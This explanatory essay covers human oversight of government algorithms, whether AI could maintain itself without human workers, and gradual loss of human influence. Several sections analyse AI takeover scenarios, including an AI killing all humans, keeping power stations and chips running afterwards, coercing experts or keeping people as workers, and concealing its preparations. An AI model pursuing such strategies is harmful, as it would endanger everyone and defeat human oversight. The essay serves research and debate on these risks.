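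The grading of Britain's 2020 school exams is an example of oversight without authority. An algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but hiring more advisers would not have helped because the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Staffing most directly affects the assumption that overseers are able to do the task. The remedies the EDPS recommends include training, regular audits, checks on samples of decisions, and appropriate and sufficient time for review. An organisation can work out how many reviewers it needs only after measuring how long a proper review takes. If a review takes six minutes and 1,000 cases arrive each week, the organisation needs 100 hours of review a week, or about three full-time people once it allows for breaks, training and leave. The EDPS report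 does not offer legal interpretation, so ignoring its advice does not in itself break the law.

### Whether the law should rely on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that governments use the promise of oversight to justify adopting flawed algorithms, and that front-line staff then take the blame for failures that began with the agency or the developer.

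His second argument would hold even if reviewers were fairly good. Suppose they catch 60% of an algorithm's harmful decisions. If the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, they prevent 60% of the harm. But if the agency chose it because reviewers would be checking it, and it makes three times as many harmful decisions as the alternative, the 40% they miss leave people worse off, with 1.2 times as many harmful decisions as under the alternative. Whether this happens depends on how agencies make decisions, which is harder to measure than how well reviewers perform.

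Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both. This would probably have stopped some bad systems, but it would be expensive for a small town council, and officials might keep a worse manual process because they don't have to justify it.

The reason to keep human oversight is that technical safeguards leave some risks uncovered. Gaube and colleagues describe it as one safety layer in a larger risk management system, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. People can take over when a system reaches its limits, and they can object that a decision is unfair even though it follows the rules. Gaube and colleagues also want oversight to extend beyond individual decisions, with developers looking for patterns across many cases, such as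 worsening accuracy, and compliance staff checking that the organisation follows the law. A small team may find a worsening trend in a month's records more easily than it could catch each error as it happened.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis. They cite his point that oversight may sometimes be impossible for humans, and their warning about an illusion of control fits his argument. They disagree with him mainly about what a government should do when it lacks evidence that oversight works. Green would hold back the system until that evidence exists. His answer is stronger for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing a child from a family. Where mistakes are easy to correct, a trial with planted errors and a capped workload could produce the evidence without much harm.

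Either way, the evidence goes out of date. If an agency's four reviewers catch 90% of planted errors in January, but only two remain in June with twice the work each, the January result doesn't show that those two can still catch 90%.

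## Whether automated systems could run without human maintainers

Workload caps, drills and safe defaults all assume that somebody is there to set them and to repair the machines. Without people, some machines might run only until they broke, while others might repair themselves or make replacements. A space probe may run for decades without physical maintenance, but it cannot replace a dead battery. A factory with spare motors and a robot to fit them can replace failed motors until the spares run out. It then needs motors from a second factory, which needs its own copper, electricity and spare parts.

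### What self-sufficient AI would need

Self-sufficient AI means AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes it as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which is so vaguely defined that some people think it already exists. AI systems would pass her test if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

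Without human maintainers, automated systems would need robots to run and repair the power stations and data centres that keep them switched on. The systems could make some extra copies of themselves by running more efficiently on the same chips. To make more copies than that, they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also need transport between these places and new robots to replace worn-out ones.

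Chips are probably the hardest part. Making them can take more than a thousand steps and, for some types, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Production can stop if even one input runs out.

An AI that could run a power station does not count as self-sufficient if people still run all the power stations. Cotra expects the gap between ability and actual use to be short, because AI companies would race to automate their own supply chain. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. That seems optimistic, since a chip factory alone typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). She answers that earlier AI systems will already have automated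 much of the work by then.

### Ten years or fifty

In 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, debated how soon AI might become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars. In the debate, published by the magazine *Asterisk* as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, has a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

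Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because robots struggle to pick things up without crushing them and cost too much to repair. Lee also points to durability, since a human body can work for decades and nobody would buy a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week.

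Lee also distrusts forecasts that assume a working machine will soon be common. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots.

Simple doubling gives a similar answer. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million by the end of the fourteenth. Ten million might still be enough, because a robot that worked around the clock would put in about four times the hours of a full-time employee. If the robots were as capable as people and seldom broke down, ten million could replace 40 million workers.

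Reliability matters more than that head start in hours. A fleet of robots can maintain itself only if

hours of robot work per repair < hours a robot runs between faults

where the work includes making the spare parts. Suppose a robot runs for a week, or 168 hours, between faults. If each repair takes 40 hours of robot work, repairs use up about 24% of the fleet's time. If each takes 200 hours, the fleet breaks down faster than it can repair itself, however many robots it has.

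Cotra and Lee also disagree about tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

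Lee isn't sure full automation would be so profitable. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire somebody for the remainder. This is his most persuasive point, because AI can't be self-sufficient unless the remainder is automated too. A mine may gain almost nothing by replacing its last mechanic, and that mechanic's work is probably the hardest to automate, as Bainbridge argued about control rooms. Cotra's best answer is that general-purpose robots might learn many jobs at once, as language models learned to write both essays and code, so companies wouldn't need a separate business case for automating each job.

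People would have to build the first such robots, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges. It predicts that AI systems would design the robots and manage the workers who build them. Growth would be gradual at first, then speed up as machines took over the work. Cotra also thinks that a far more intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and have people develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that this is possible but thinks it could take decades, and neither of them has evidence that would settle the date.

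### Whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself

An AI that is not self-sufficient needs living people, so AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself. Its essay responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

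The AI would still need electricity, and power stations need people to run them and replace broken parts. AI Impacts estimates that graphics chips, which most AI systems run on, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires a global supply chain, which depends on much knowledge that engineers have never written down.

AI Impacts considers several ways an AI might deal with its need for human maintainers. It might work out how to do everything alone, but it would be risking its survival on untested skills. If it practised first, people could notice it making chips or running its own power grid more easily than they could notice it lying about its goals. It could persuade or force experts to help, but it would need them in many countries at once. The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals and wanting to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without such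 goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to kill everyone.

Readers raised further objections in comments on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. One thought that an AI able to kill everyone at once would be unlikely to overlook its need for power, and would make itself independent of humans first. Another suggested that it might keep some people alive to work, find a simpler way to make chips, or start with enough automated industry to have years to learn the rest.

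Other critics argue that the AI could let most of the grid fail. One data centre beside a hydroelectric dam or a solar farm might be enough to start with, and stored fuel would last longer once homes and factories stopped using it. The AI would not need a chip factory at first if it could build one before its chips wore out.

A reader on LessWrong also described a much less capable AI that imitates a film villain without thinking ahead. It does enormous damage and later finds that it needs a repair, but nobody is available to do it. AI Impacts' argument does not apply to such an AI, because the AI would not have worked out that it needed people.

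### How long power stations and data centres run unattended

No one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una estimates this for the United States and Canada. The column answers a question about a horror film, but the writer had spent many months in power-station control rooms and asked other experts.

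| Power source | Estimated time without staff | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | Alarms that need an answer every 1–3 hours; coal running low |
| Natural gas | One to three days | Falling pipeline pressure; more complex plants need more attention |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault or check that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

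The grid would probably fail before its best power stations did, because a fault in one place can overload another. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours and darkness across most of both countries within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were at work. Those operators isolated part of western New York, which kept nearly 6,000 megawatts running and later helped to restart the grid.

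The estimates are rough and old. When Una wrote, coal produced about half of US electricity, and it now produces far less. Newer plants may also need less attention. Una expected a few places near hydroelectric dams to keep their power, which supports one of the critics' points. Una also wrote that, with advance warning, operators could cut off whole areas and run power stations separately. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand and could make it last six months or more at lower output. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more, and hydroelectric plants until an essential part failed. An AI that had prepared would therefore have power for much longer than one that attacked on impulse.

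Software might take over some of the operators' work. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested controllers that reroute power in small simulated grids. With a controller that did nothing, the five-node grid survived for about 10% of the possible time and the 14-node grid for 18%. All the other controllers achieved the best possible result on the five-node grid without attacks. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes a simulated grid where doing nothing worked most of the time, so the results depend heavily on how difficult the grid is to control.

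The number of possible control choices grows quickly with the size of a power grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 150 ways to rearrange the connections inside substations in a test grid with 14 substations, and 66,810 in one with 36. Real grids are far larger. The paper considers the best possible control of these connections to be beyond current methods. Even a perfect controller could only switch equipment on and off or reroute power, so a person or robot would still have to replace a burnt-out transformer.

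Data centres can run for a long time without repairs. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, and raised it two years later. The servers had failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft thought the nitrogen inside had reduced corrosion, and that having nobody there to bump into the equipment may also have helped. But the container's power came by cable from a grid on shore that people maintained. A data centre that loses grid power usually has only enough diesel to run for a few days.

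Large AI systems can also work around broken parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and people had to step in significantly only three times. The software kept the training going but didn't repair the faulty hardware.

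A data centre could therefore keep running past the expected life of its chips, with fewer of them working. If 6% of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 11 years. An AI could use fewer chips at a time and keep the others as spares. The cooling system may be a more urgent problem, because one failed pump could shut down thousands of working chips on the same day.

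Replacing the chips is much harder than keeping them running. Companies can build a chip factory in three to five years because they hire experienced builders and buy machines from an existing industry. The AI would first have to recreate that industry, so it might not finish a factory before its chips failed, even if they lasted five to seven years. The critics are probably right that a prepared AI could keep running for years, but they have given much less reason to think that it could learn to reproduce itself in that time, unless robots already did most of the work when the people died.

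### Pandemics and ageing populations

Maintainers can also become unavailable without an attack. US planners in the 2000s assumed that 40% of workers might be absent at the peak of a severe pandemic because they were ill, caring for relatives or afraid of infection. New York's grid operator housed its staff on site in 2020 to prevent such absences, but a country could not do the same for every lorry driver and water engineer.

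A short staff absence can do lasting damage if unfixed problems cause new ones. In the earlier example of such a backlog, the full staff could fix 100 problems a week but could no longer catch up once more than 100 were waiting. If an outbreak keeps 40% of them away, a backlog that starts at zero reaches 73 after three weeks, which the full staff can still clear when they return, and 107 after four weeks, which they cannot.

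Deaths among specialists take much longer to make up for. If a pandemic killed 100 of the 1,000 experts in the earlier example and the number of trainees stayed the same, the shortfall would halve about every 13 or 14 years. Training more people would help, but the surviving experts would have to teach them while doing their dead colleagues' work.

Population ageing is slower, and officials can predict it. Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projected in 2023 that the number of people aged 15 to 64 would fall from 75 million in 2020 to 45 million in 2070, or about 1% a year. According to the infrastructure ministry, 37% of Japan's road bridges were at least 50 years old in 2023, and 75% will be by 2040. Municipalities maintain most of these bridges, but about a quarter of municipalities have no technical staff and about half have five or fewer.

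If the number of maintainers also fell by 1% a year, there would be about 2.4 times as many old bridges per maintainer in 2040 as in 2023. Towns can hire contractors, but contractors recruit from the same shrinking population, and several towns may want the same firm after an earthquake. Drones can shorten inspections, but a crew still has to make the repairs. A town with fewer residents may also be able to close some bridges, which is the surest way to reduce the work.

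Lee argues that companies will automate most of a job and hire someone for the rest. Worker shortages could weaken this argument, because the last 1% of a job becomes worth automating if there is nobody to hire. Shortages might therefore bring self-sufficient AI closer, but a robot that only replaces a missing bridge inspector still depends on people for its power, parts and chips.

### How the need for people protects them

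People can refuse to work for a system that needs them. In January 2019, during a long US government shutdown, a small number of unpaid air traffic controllers stayed away from work, and the FAA briefly halted flights into LaGuardia. Politicians agreed to reopen the government later that day. They were under other pressure too, so the absences may only have hastened the agreement. If air traffic control had been fully automated, no one could have added to that pressure by refusing to do the job.

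Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that societies serve people partly because they need them. Some of people's influence comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and the rest comes from being useful. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reason to educate people and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

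If AI did most of the work that governments now need people to do, citizens could lose much of their influence over the state. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy or skilled. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Automated security forces would not refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, and they could use surveillance to stop protests early.

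People could lose influence to automated systems without any AI trying to seize power. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did the same might fear falling behind other countries. Losing influence in one area could also make it harder to keep in another, because companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

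The protection that comes from needing human workers could fade long before machines can do without them. Cotra and Lee discuss a world in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical jobs it cannot. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, partly because the jobs are so scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She worries about that number falling, because whoever controls a system would struggle to keep ten million workers obedient but could bribe or threaten 500 one by one.

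Dependence on people also gives power to those in critical jobs, who may use it badly. XZ Utils, like curl, depended on its maintainers, and an attacker gained control of it by becoming one. Giving one technician the power to shut down a hospital does not make it safer. Dependence on people protects best when many people share the work and none of them can do serious harm alone, which is also how an organisation would guard against illness and retirement.

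### Whether votes, law and ownership would be enough

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved but could deny them almost all rights, because they used violence to force them to work. People can also keep influence without working. Pensioners vote, own property and can sue, and governments often take great care not to upset them. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gets rich without much of its citizens' labour.

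These examples show that labour is only one source of influence, but none of them shows what happens when nearly everybody's labour loses its value. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. Norway still taxes its workers and needs people to staff its courts, army and oil platforms. At most, Norway's case suggests that it helps to have strong institutions in place before the change.

Redistribution could keep people prosperous. Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles the total to 200 but cuts the workers' share to 10%, so workers receive 20 and owners 180. Taxing the owners' income at about 22% and giving the revenue to the workers would bring the workers back to 60. They would be as well off as before, but their share of the total would have halved to 30%.

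Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through taxes, benefits or shares in companies but still lose influence, which they call "relative disempowerment". They worry that the government would gain power over people who depended on its payments just as it stopped depending on their taxes. Widespread ownership avoids part of this problem, because shareholders do not have to ask an official for income. But a shareholder whose dividend is withheld still needs a court and somebody to enforce its judgment.

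Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that such scenarios show people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. People organise, change their minds and resist new technology, and they may do so because of what they expect AI to do, long before it happens. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail.

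Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and push back, so the criticism is somewhat too strong. But Jedlička is right that they give resistance little chance of success. He doesn't estimate that chance either, and he expects serious conflict, which could itself do harm. Resistance would probably work best while strikes and refusals still hurt governments and companies, so people who want legal protection from AI have a reason to seek it early.

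Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes, which could show that people were losing influence. Cotra wants to map the AI supply chain and count the people it still needs, which would show how many people could still stop the system by not working.
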